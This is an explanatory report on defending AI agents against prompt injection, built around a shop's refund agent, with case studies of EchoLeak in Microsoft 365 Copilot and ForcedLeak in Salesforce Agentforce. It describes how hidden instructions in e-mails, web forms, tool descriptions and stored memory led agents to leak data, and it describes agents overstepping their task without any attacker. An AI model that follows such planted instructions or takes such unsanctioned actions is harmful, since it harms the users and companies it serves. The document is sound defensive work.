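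*The LLMbda Calculus* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the remaining failures of four independently designed systems. In one recurring case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to instructions in a document. If an attacker has altered the document, the agent must either carry out the attack or fail to do what the user asked. CaMeL does not aim to stop this kind of attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* regards such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general. That seems right, because a label can show who wrote the document but not whether its instructions are correct.

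The paper also reports that CaMeL's planner can defeat the system's protection on such tasks. When the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner, which never saw the file, wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the policy checks off, an attacker could then choose the tools through the file.

The shop can make some refunds depend on better evidence. If the courier's system records damage on delivery, and customers can't write to that system, the policy could allow an automatic refund when that record exists. The customer's e-mail would only prompt the agent to check for the record. Fraudsters would fail this test, but so would honest customers whose lamps broke inside an undamaged box. The shop would have to refuse those customers, trust them or ask a person to decide.

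### Asking a person to approve

When an action fails the policy check, most designs ask the user whether to allow it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that measurements of how much provenance tracking limits an agent should account for these approvals. Evaluations usually compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that acts freely. In practice, a cautious company would require approval for every consequential action by the undefended agent. It is fairer to compare how much each agent can do with the same number of approvals.

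The team counted approvals for completed tasks on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole set. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with about the same share of tasks completed. The team's own design, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

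Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a harmless e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the e-mail once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking for ten separate approvals. But endorsement makes the whole text trusted, so a user who overlooks a planted task approves that as well. Approving each call gives the user another chance to notice it.

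The number of approval requests at the shop depends on which actions need trusted data. Replies to customers could go out without approval under the rule about permitted readers. If only refunds need a person's approval, and the shop issues 20 a day, Mira would get 20 requests a day instead of one for each of the 1,000 sessions. She could reasonably check the courier's record for all 20.

None of these studies measured how carefully real users read an agent's requests or how often they approve harmful ones. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves the harmless actions and stops the harmful ones, so their finding that no AgentDojo attack succeeded depends partly on that assumption. They also warn of fatigue from frequent approval requests, but the research they cite dates from 2011 and 2016, before such agents existed. Aljumaily and colleagues also assumed an error rate for their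 simulated reviewer.

Willison's post on CaMeL gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing e-mail while jet-lagged. His mistake shows that expertise is not reliable protection, though we can't infer from one case how often this happens. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge user fatigue as a weakness of their system.

The content of the request probably matters as much as the number of requests. An attacker may influence the explanation the user sees, so Kolluri and colleagues propose showing the labels and the data's origin, which the attacker can't alter. They left designing such a screen to future work. "Refund 35 euros on order 9120?" gives Mira little reason to hesitate. A note that the claim of damage comes only from the customer would at least show her what to check.

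### From research to products

FIDES is the clearest case of adoption. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that the company had released it in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES runs as middleware, a layer between the agent and its tools, where it carries the labels through each tool call and enforces the policies before a sensitive tool runs. The release makes the method available to developers, but it doesn't show how many finished products use it. Developers still have to label the data correctly and decide which tools are sensitive.

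Kolluri and colleagues, writing in February 2026, name OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as other products that have relied on user confirmation. In the Visual Studio Code editor, Copilot Chat could read data on its own but had to ask the user before using other tools. Whether it asked depended on the type of tool, regardless of whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

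## Which attacks does each control stop, and what do they stop together?

The online shop could use content screening, anomaly detection, scoped tokens, an enforcing proxy and provenance rules all at once. Each one takes money or time, or makes the agent less useful, so the shop needs to know which attacks each would stop and which would get past all five.

Besides putting requests in a hostile e-mail, an attacker can change the description that tells the model what a tool does, plant text in the memory where the agent keeps notes between sessions, or copy the agent's access token. The agent can also do more than the shop wanted when nobody is attacking it.

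The table assumes Mira's token and the shop's proxy policy. "Limits" means that the attack can succeed but the control restricts the harm.

| Attack | Content screening | Anomaly detection | Scoped token | Enforcing proxy | Provenance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside scope, such as deleting an account | Sometimes | Usually, because the agent never deletes accounts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse if a stranger's text prompted the action |
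| Permitted refund made for the attacker | Rarely, because a false complaint reads like a true one | Rarely for one refund, sometimes for a pattern across sessions | No | Limits the number and size of refunds | No, if a customer's word is enough for a refund |
| Data sent to an approved destination | Sometimes | Rarely, because the destination is normal | No, unless it also limits what the agent can look up | No, unless it also limits lookups or checks the content | Refuse if a stranger's text prompted the message |
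| False summary | Sometimes | Rarely, because the agent makes no unusual call | No | No | No, but labels can show staff the source |
| Poisoned tool description or stored memory | Only if the classifier reads these texts too | Sometimes, but not if the poison was there during the baseline period | Limits the agent to granted actions | Limits the agent to allowed calls | Refuse if the label stays with the text in storage |
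| Stolen token | No, because the thief sends the agent no text | Sometimes, if the calls come from a new place or at odd hours | Limits the thief to its scopes and lifetime | Limits the thief if there is no way around the proxy | No, because the thief's calls carry no reliable record |
| Agent oversteps with no attacker | No, because there is no hostile text | Sometimes | Refuses what the shop did not grant | Refuses what the policy does not allow | No, if everything the agent read was trusted |

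The entry in the screening column is so often "sometimes" because a classifier looks for embedded instructions, whatever their purpose. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields lists fraud and manipulated content among the attacks it covers, but its example is a planted command to publish a false security warning on a company blog. A customer who lies about a lamp gives no command, so the classifier has little to detect.

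Preventing leaks depends more on controlling the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues found that all 41 defences they reviewed try to prevent unauthorised actions, but only 17 also protect confidential data. Fifteen of those 17 do so by constraining what the agent does. None of the 41 protects availability, for example against an injection that traps the agent in an endless loop. To protect availability, the shop would need ordinary limits on running time and spending.

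### Poisoned tools, stored text and stolen tokens

Microsoft (2025) warns that a tool can change after a user has approved it, and recommends checks on the software supply chain as well as content screening. Suppose the shop approves a courier's tracking tool, and a later version of the tool's description adds an instruction to include the customer's home address in every query. A classifier that screens only e-mails would miss this. The proxy could keep a copy of the approved description and, if the text changes, block the tool until someone has reviewed the new version. This check would catch any change to the description, but it would not help if the description was already hostile when the shop approved it.

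When an agent stores text from an attack, the attack can take effect later, in a different session. The agent might read a hostile e-mail on Monday, save a note about it, and act on the note in another customer's session on Friday. If the software records the agent as the note's author, the provenance rules will classify the note as trusted. Wang and colleagues note that most studies treat an agent's reference database as trusted, so test results provide little evidence about attacks through stored text.

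A thief with a stolen token doesn't need to fool the model. Unless the token is tied to a secret key, it gives the thief access to everything in its scope until it expires or the shop revokes it. Revoking access can also interrupt legitimate work. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company disabled the connection to Drift, a Salesloft app, after a security incident in August 2025. The next day it disabled every other Salesloft integration as a precaution.

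### An agent that oversteps without an attacker

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions because their access exceeded their intended authority. Bhushan recommends short-lived credentials that grant less access each time one agent or tool hands work to another.

This works when the agent has permissions its job does not require. At the shop, the agent could also overstep by using permissions its job does require. Mira might tell the agent to clear the complaints queue by evening, and the agent might refund every customer without checking the orders. The token allows these refunds, and the provenance rules may allow them too, because the instruction came from Mira. A monitor that compares actions with instructions could also accept them, since refunds clear the queue.

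The proxy would at least stop the agent after 20 refunds. It could also require an order lookup before each refund. These rules work without anyone knowing why the agent misbehaved, so they help against mistakes as well as attacks.

### Lower odds and limited losses

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes a successful attack less likely. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

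The shop limits the agent to 20 refunds a day of at most 100 euros each, so the agent can pay out at most 2,000 euros a day without a person's approval. A filter sets no such ceiling, because the loss depends on how many attacks arrive and how good they are. Suppose every hostile e-mail asks for 100 euros, the filter misses 5% of them, and every missed e-mail succeeds. The table shows the average daily loss in euros.

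| Hostile e-mails in a day | No control | Filter only | Refund limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The filter reduces losses more on days when the attacker never reaches the refund limit, while the limit reduces them more on the worst days. The limit also matters more if the attacker adapts, because someone who finds one wording that reliably passes the filter can reuse it. Losses with the filter alone would then approach those with no control, but the refund limit would still cap them.

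The 2,000 euros cover only refunds. A leaked address has no fixed price, and a false summary can cause a loss of any size, depending on what staff do after reading it. The shop can instead limit leaks by the number of customers exposed. If each session can read only one authenticated customer's orders, a hijacked session exposes at most one customer.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose one detector misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. The chance that an attack gets past both is

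P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If one detector misses 10% of attacks and a second misses 20%, together they miss 2% (0.10 × 0.20) when their failures are independent. If every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second, together they miss 10%, and the second detector adds no protection.

The shop would therefore let through anything from 20 to 100 of every 1,000 attacks, and it could not work out the exact number from the two separate miss rates. To find out, it would have to test the second detector on the attacks that got past the first. If half of those also got past the second, the combined miss rate would be 5%.

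Attackers who adapt raise the figure, because they keep revising a text until it passes every detector. Nasr and colleagues got past every combination of detectors they tried. Detectors are more likely to be independent when they examine different things, such as incoming text and outgoing calls, although an attacker can still work on getting past each in turn.

False alarms add up too. If the detectors flag 1% and 2% of honest sessions, and either can raise an alert, together they flag between 2% and 3%, or 20 to 30 false alerts a day for the shop. The shop will get at least the worse detector's false alarms, whether or not the second detector catches attacks the first one misses.

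A refund limit used alongside a detector doesn't need to catch the attacks the detector misses, so it doesn't matter whether the two fail on the same texts.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending an employee an e-mail. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

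The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents. The hidden instructions made Copilot put confidential details in a web address in its answer, and the employee's browser contacted that address automatically.

Three controls should have prevented this attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the e-mail read like instructions to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser could load content only from a list of approved domains, but a Microsoft service on that list could forward the request to the attacker.

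Only the classifier was probabilistic. The link filter and the list of domains were deterministic code, and they failed because their rules left gaps. A deterministic control gives a guarantee only for the cases its rules cover. Multiplying the three failure rates would have made the system look safer than it was, because the researchers looked for a way past each control in turn, and each gap stayed open after they found it.

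A narrower token wouldn't have helped much, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read and was meant to search all of it. Anomaly detection would probably have missed the attack too, since the trace would have contained a normal question, a normal search and a request to a Microsoft domain.

A provenance rule could have stopped the attack. Ravia argues that an e-mail from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on internal data. Software could enforce this by blocking the automatic loading of web content in any answer influenced by an outside e-mail. The rule would not depend on recognising the attack or on the destination's reputation. It would have to cover how the answer is displayed as well as tool calls, because the leak happened in the browser.

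*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also recommends access control based on provenance. It mentions reports that Microsoft's patches let organisations stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. This restores the boundary, but Copilot may then ignore a client's e-mail that an employee needs. Aim Security instead developed a commercial guardrail to detect such attacks at runtime, which would again catch them only with some probability.

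Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. INCIBE's public vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The case shows that the controls could fail together, but not how often attackers manage this against real companies.

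### An expired domain in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for building agents that use those records. On 28 July 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw that it later named ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) quotes both companies' accounts.

The attack started with a web form that strangers can use to ask a company to contact them. The attacker's text was saved in the customer database and had no effect until an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent then followed the instructions hidden in the attacker's text as well as the employee's. It looked up information about other potential customers and sent it out in a request for an image.

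Salesforce's software allowed such requests only to approved domains. The code enforced this list as designed, but one domain on it had expired, and anyone could buy it for about five dollars. Noma's researchers write, in a post that Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, that the leak would have been impossible without a way past the list.

An up-to-date list would have stopped the leak by the route that Noma used, and so would narrower permission to read records. The agent was dealing with a single enquiry, so the system could have given it only that person's record, and the attacker would have learned nothing about anyone else. Narrower permission suits Agentforce better than Copilot, whose users want answers from everything they can read.

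A provenance rule that lets data go only to permitted readers could still have failed, because the system would have counted the expired domain as Salesforce's. But one that blocks outgoing requests after the agent has read a stranger's text would have worked regardless of who owned the domain.

Anomaly detection would have had little to flag because, as a post published by O'Reilly points out, every security control registered legitimate traffic to a trusted domain. A detector could have caught only the unusual lookup of many records in a session about one enquiry, and only if it checked for that.

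Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. In August 2025, before Noma published its findings, Salesforce had also made human confirmation the default for several agent actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords. The advisories do not mention ForcedLeak, and confirming those actions would not have stopped data from leaving in an image request. A newer product removes web addresses unless the customer has added them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. This default is safer, but each customer now has a list that can go out of date.

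### Should enforcement come first?

The O'Reilly post argues that teams should identify the worst thing each action could do and write a fixed rule for every dangerous one before hardening the agent's inputs any further. A rule can check definitively whether a payment exceeds a limit, but recognising disguised instructions is an open-ended problem because attackers can always invent another disguise. The post also warns against relying on experience, since each day without an incident makes the next risky connection feel safer.

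The post's own example shows a limit of this approach. A procurement agent may approve invoices of up to 50,000 dollars from registered suppliers, and a person must review anything above 10,000. False invoices for 9,000 dollars from a registered supplier would pass every time. A rate limit, which the post mentions elsewhere, would cap the total, but no rule in the example can detect a false invoice. For decisions that depend on judgement, the post relies on reversible actions and human review.

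Enforcement can also make an agent much less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that none combined strong protection, useful work and low delay. Some that constrained actions cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, while others refused so early that the agent could not do complex tasks. Defences that only processed text were cheaper but gave no robust protection. A fixed policy for the shop's repetitive work should avoid most of these problems.

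The fraudulent refund passes every permission check. Discovering the fraud requires looking beyond the call itself, for example at the courier's records or the customer's earlier claims. Supporters of monitoring therefore argue that a company relying on enforcement alone will keep losing money, up to the limit every day, without knowing it.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the loss. If an attacker takes the full amount each day, then

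total loss ≤ 2,000 euros × number of days until someone notices

Enforcement limits how much the shop can lose per day, and monitoring reduces the number of days before someone notices. At 2,000 euros a day, the shop would lose up to 6,000 euros if it noticed after three days and up to 60,000 if it noticed after 30. The limit should come first because it works from the first day, when a detector has no baseline yet. Without it, the shop could lose more in one night than in a month with the limit, even with a good review the next morning.

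The limit does much less against a patient attacker. Two false refunds of 100 euros a day would stay well below it and cost 73,000 euros a year. A detector that compares sessions with normal behaviour would probably miss them too. Checking a random sample of refunds by hand works better. If two of the day's 20 refunds are false and staff investigate three of the 20, they have a 28% chance of picking at least one false refund that day and about a 90% chance within a week. These figures assume that an investigation always identifies a false refund.

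## What threat modelling is left to the product owner?

The online shop's proxy caps refunds at 100 euros each and 20 a day, but somebody at the shop had to choose those limits. Such choices come from threat modelling, in which a team sets out what a system is for, how someone could misuse it and what harm would follow, then decides what to change and which risks to accept. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats threat modelling as part of design and development. Microsoft describes it as an ongoing practice rather than a one-time checklist.

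Much of this work falls to the product owner, the person or team that decides what the agent is for, which tools it gets and which remaining risk is acceptable. Mira is the product owner at the shop. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, suggest that many companies skip this work. They write that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no matching threat models. This is an impression from conversations, not a survey result.

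### What a supplier cannot know

A gateway supplier can block refunds above 100 euros, but it can't know whether 100 is the right limit, because a loss of 2,000 euros a day might close a small shop and hardly matter to a large one. It also doesn't know which of two identical 35-euro refunds is fraudulent.

A supplier also doesn't know whose text the shop can trust. For example, customers might fill in the delivery-notes field of the order database themselves. A supplier that labelled the whole database as trusted because it looks internal would let a stranger's instructions in through that field. Somebody who knows how the shop works has to point this out.

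OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. A gateway could also stop the agent, but only if the company had already configured it to distinguish renewing a contract from paying an invoice.

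David C therefore tells risk owners, as well as developers, to manage the remaining risk through the system's design, construction and operation.

### What the shop has to decide

Mira's team starts with the decisions below. The order follows Microsoft's advice to begin with assets, the things worth protecting, before thinking about attacks.

| Decision | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer complaints about orders and pay small refunds, but offer no discounts and change no accounts |
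| Assets | Money, customers' addresses and purchases, the shop's reputation, staff time |
| Who can write to each input | Anyone can write an e-mail, customers write delivery notes, and only the courier writes damage reports |
| Tools and their combinations | Five tools, with special care where the agent can both look up orders and send e-mail |
| Limits | 100 euros per refund, 20 refunds a day, one customer's orders per session |
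| Approvals | Staff decide on every refund after the 20th |
| Monitoring | Staff count refunds across sessions and investigate a few at random each day |
| Response | The shift leader may stop the agent at any hour without asking anyone |
| Accepted risk | A named person signs for each kind of loss that remains |

Without the row that states the agent's purpose, nobody can tell whether an agent that offers an angry customer a discount is doing its job well or exceeding it.

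### A threat model for the support agent

The team now assumes that an attacker can call each tool directly with any arguments, the worst case that David C tells designers to plan for. They therefore don't have to guess how good an injection would have to be. For each tool, they write down what the attacker could do, which control applies and what harm is still possible.

| Tool | What an attacker could do with it directly | Control | What remains | Who accepts it |
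|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Read every customer's complaints | The proxy opens only the ticket that the session is about | The hostile text still reaches the model | Mira |
| Look up orders | Copy all customers' addresses and purchases | The proxy returns only the logged-in customer's orders | One customer's data, if the attacker has stolen that customer's login | The managing director |
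| Issue refunds | Refund order after order | Original payment method, 100 euros each, 20 a day | False complaints, up to 2,000 euros a day | The head of finance |
| Send e-mail | Send anything to anyone in the shop's name | The ticket's sender must be the only recipient | The agent can still write anything to that person | Nobody |
| Write a summary for staff | Tell staff any story, with the shop's own agent as the apparent source | A label shows that the claim comes only from the customer, next to facts from the order database | Staff may believe a plausible lie | Mira |

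When the team filled in the e-mail row, it became clear why nobody would sign for it. The recipient rule still protects other customers' addresses, but an attacker could forge a customer's address as the sender of an e-mail and hide instructions in it telling the agent to include a link in its answer. The proxy would allow the reply, and the customer would receive a phishing link in a genuine e-mail from the shop. An honest-looking complaint could also make the agent promise 500 euros in compensation, and the shop would have to argue with the customer about whether the promise is binding.

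### Taking outbound mail away

The team removes free-text e-mail from every session that reads a stranger's text, rather than adding a classifier for outgoing e-mails, which an attacker might get past. In those sessions, the agent can only pick one of eight standard replies, such as "We have refunded your order". Ordinary code fills in the order number and date from the database and sends the reply to the address stored with the order.

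An attacker who controls the agent completely now controls only the choice of reply. With eight possibilities, that choice carries

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of information, which leaves no room for a link, a promise or another customer's address. The worst result is that a customer gets the wrong standard reply, and Mira is willing to accept that.

The change takes some staff time. Some complaints need a proper answer, so the agent drafts one and a person sends it. If this happens in one session in ten, staff get 100 drafts a day. At two minutes each, the drafts take about three hours and 20 minutes a day.

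The shop still needs the limit on order lookups even if an employee approves the drafts. OpenAI makes this point with a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. A person's approval controls whether a draft is sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and their contents could still leak through another permitted route. A tired employee at the shop could also overlook an address in the middle of a long draft.

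OpenAI's guide proposes three measures for comparing designs like these. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible even when the controls work as intended, which at the shop includes 2,000 euros of false refunds a day and one customer's data per stolen login. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before somebody else has to make a decision. For refunds, that is 20 payments of 100 euros, because a person decides on the next one.

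Another question in the guide is which effects are irreversible. The shop may recover part of a false refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to an outsider. Mira's team therefore spends more effort on the order lookup than the likely financial loss from a leak would justify.

### How much loss to accept

The head of finance has to sign for false refunds of up to 2,000 euros a day, and could reasonably ask why staff don't simply check every refund. A check pays for itself when

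p × r × A > c

Here p is the share of refunds that are fraudulent, r is the share of frauds a reviewer catches, A is the refund amount and c is the cost of checking the refund.

Suppose a check takes five minutes of an employee's time at 30 euros an hour, so c is 2.50 euros. If 5% of refunds are fraudulent and reviewers catch 80% of the frauds, checking pays above

A = 2.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 62.50 euros

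The shop could therefore hold refunds above about 60 euros until a person has checked them, and pay smaller ones automatically. Checking a 35-euro refund would cost 2.50 euros and save 1.40 euros on average.

This threshold will need updating, because customers who want to cheat may notice that small claims go through faster and start claiming for cheaper lamps. If the fraudulent share of small refunds rises to 10%, the break-even point falls to about 31 euros, and the 35-euro refund becomes worth checking. The shop can estimate p from its daily random investigations, and somebody should use that estimate to recalculate the threshold every few months.

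The formula only deals with averages. If all 20 refunds on one day are hostile and each is for 100 euros, reviewing them all would cut the loss from 2,000 to about 400 euros. A shop that couldn't survive several such days might pay for the reviews even though they cost more than they save in an ordinary week.

ETSI tells companies to choose controls that match their risk tolerance and warns that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should put in writing the possible loss, their name and an end date, so that the decision is reviewed. If nobody with the authority to accept the loss will sign, the shop has to change the design or drop that use of the agent.

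### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An owner comparing several designs may want a faster check than a full table, such as whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why these three are dangerous together. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

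A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish changes containing data from those repositories.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens it. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

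- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the system needs some other reliable way to validate them.

Meta illustrates the choices with an e-mail assistant that receives a spam message written to turn it against its user. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. The shop cannot drop A, because its customers are strangers.

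An agent can also change its properties partway through a task. The shop's agent might first search the courier's public website without any access to orders, then permanently switch off its web connection before opening the customer's order. The connection must stay off because text from the website is still in the model's context, and an instruction planted there could otherwise make the agent send the order data out.

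The fraudulent refund falls outside the trifecta, which is about data theft. But a refund changes state, so under Meta's rule the agent has all three properties if the payment system counts as sensitive.

Ariel Fogel objected to the trifecta on the grounds that attacks can work with only two of the properties present, and the objection applies to Meta's rule as well. An agent with A and B but not C can still give staff a false summary that leads someone to do the damage. An agent with A and C but not B might answer comments on the shop's public page, where a hostile comment could make it publish an insult. If the owner counts the public page as a sensitive system, B covers anything an attacker might want to misuse, and the rule depends entirely on the owner's judgement of what is sensitive. An agent with B and C but not A can cause harm by misunderstanding an instruction from Mira, even with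 no stranger involved.

Meta accepts much of this. Its post says that the rule addresses the most severe consequences of injection and does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. It also warns that a user may confirm an action blindly. But the accompanying diagram labels every overlap of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

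The redesigned support agent still fails the rule because it reads strangers' text, sees a customer's order and pays refunds. A strict reading would require approval or reliable validation for every refund, but the proxy only limits the amount and doesn't validate the claim. With 20 refunds a day averaging 35 euros, approving them all would cost 50 euros in staff time and prevent about 28 euros of fraud, on the assumptions above. The shop can decide to break the rule for small refunds, provided the head of finance knows that the signature covers this exception. An agent that passes the rule still needs the table, because the rule would also allow the false summary.

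### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP list

The table can list only threats that someone on the team thought of. Published frameworks help an owner find others, and they prompt different questions.

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. A team draws a diagram of the system and goes through the six threats for each element. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) presents the method as a way to teach developers with little security background how to identify threats from a diagram.

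At the shop, considering spoofing readily identifies the forged sender address, and considering denial of service identifies an attacker who uses up the day's 20 refunds early in the morning. The fraudulent refund doesn't fit naturally into a threat category, because the customer is who they claim to be and uses a service open to every customer.

An agent also fits badly into such a diagram. Bishop Fox explains that it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one part of a system may trust it while another should treat it as a potentially malicious outsider. Huang (2025) writes in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE doesn't cover attacks on the machine learning itself or how several agents behave together. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies Huang's framework to an agent that monitors networks, makes a similar criticism.

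That framework is MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of agents and users. The owner goes through a list of threats for each layer. The observability layer is useful to the shop because its threats include tampering with the monitoring and leaks of customers' data through the logs. Some of the ecosystem layer's 13 threats, such as manipulated ratings in a marketplace for agents, don't concern a shop with a single agent.

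OWASP, a community project for software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and says more than 100 specialists contributed (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most entries to a known incident, such as EchoLeak for the entry on hijacked goals. The entry on human-agent trust describes polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, which covers the shop's false summary better than anything in STRIDE. The last entry, "rogue agents", covers agents that act against their owner's wishes without an attacker.

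| Framework | What it makes the owner ask | What it adds for the shop | Where it helps less |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | For each part of the diagram, which of six things could go wrong? | Forged senders; an attacker who uses up the refund limit | Customers who lie while using the service as intended |
| MAESTRO | For each of seven layers, who could attack it, and could the harm spread to others? | Tampering with the logs; customer data leaking through them | A small system, for which many of the listed threats are irrelevant |
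| OWASP Top 10 | Could any of ten known kinds of agent failure happen here? | Staff who trust a convincing summary; an agent that oversteps by itself | Dangers specific to one business |

Teams can combine the frameworks. Bishop Fox expects them to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and *MAESTRO*, a reference guide to the method, says that the method complements OWASP's catalogue of threats. Huang's comparison is not neutral, because he is promoting his own framework. OpenAI's guide still recommends STRIDE for agents. For a team with one agent and five tools, an afternoon with the OWASP list and a STRIDE diagram is probably enough. MAESTRO becomes more useful once several agents pass work to each other.

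### What ETSI and EU law require of whom

ETSI first published its baseline in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and the advice in the NCSC post follows that version. The baseline became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

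The standard assigns its requirements to roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a System Operator deploys it. The shop rents a model but built the agent around it, so the shop is probably both.

| Role | Some of its duties under the standard |
|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system before release; keep an audit trail; tell operators about threats it cannot resolve |
| System Operator | Test before deployment; choose controls in line with its risk tolerance; log system and user actions; pass on unresolved threats to users |
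| Both | Analyse threats, again whenever a setting changes; grant only the permissions that the system needs; maintain and test an incident plan |

A model supplier that follows the standard therefore has to tell the shop that prompt injection remains unsolved, and the shop has to tell its staff. The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its provision on threat modelling gives other examples, such as poisoned training data. A product owner who worked only from that provision could miss the main danger to a support agent. Where a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, the standard also requires technical measures to support that oversight. Mira can't just write "staff check the summary" in the table, because staff also need a screen that shows them what to check.

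The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. ETSI notes that its Developers can be providers under the Act and that its System Operators can be deployers, or providers as well if they change the system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after a postponement that the National Law Review reported in July 2026. An agent that pays small refunds probably doesn't count as high-risk under the Act.

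The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU. It could apply to a firm that sells proxy software to the shop, but not to the shop when it builds an agent for its own use. It may also not cover a gateway offered only as an online service. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including a secure default configuration, apply from 11 December 2027.

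Neither law sets the number of false refunds Mira should tolerate. The Cyber Resilience Act could mean that her proxy comes with safer default settings, but she would still have to decide which people the agent may write to.

### Safe defaults and careful configuration

Advocates of secure-by-design want products that are safe before the customer changes any setting. The history of SQL injection supports their case. David C recalls that those attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern if companies build language models into most of their applications without designing for the risk. Better defaults also protect the many owners who will never think about the problem.

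Meta suggests one such default for agents. Each tool could declare which of the Rule of Two's properties it brings, so software can refuse a combination of tools or ask for approval before the agent has all three. Mira would then have received a warning when she connected order lookups to e-mail, instead of discovering the problem in a table.

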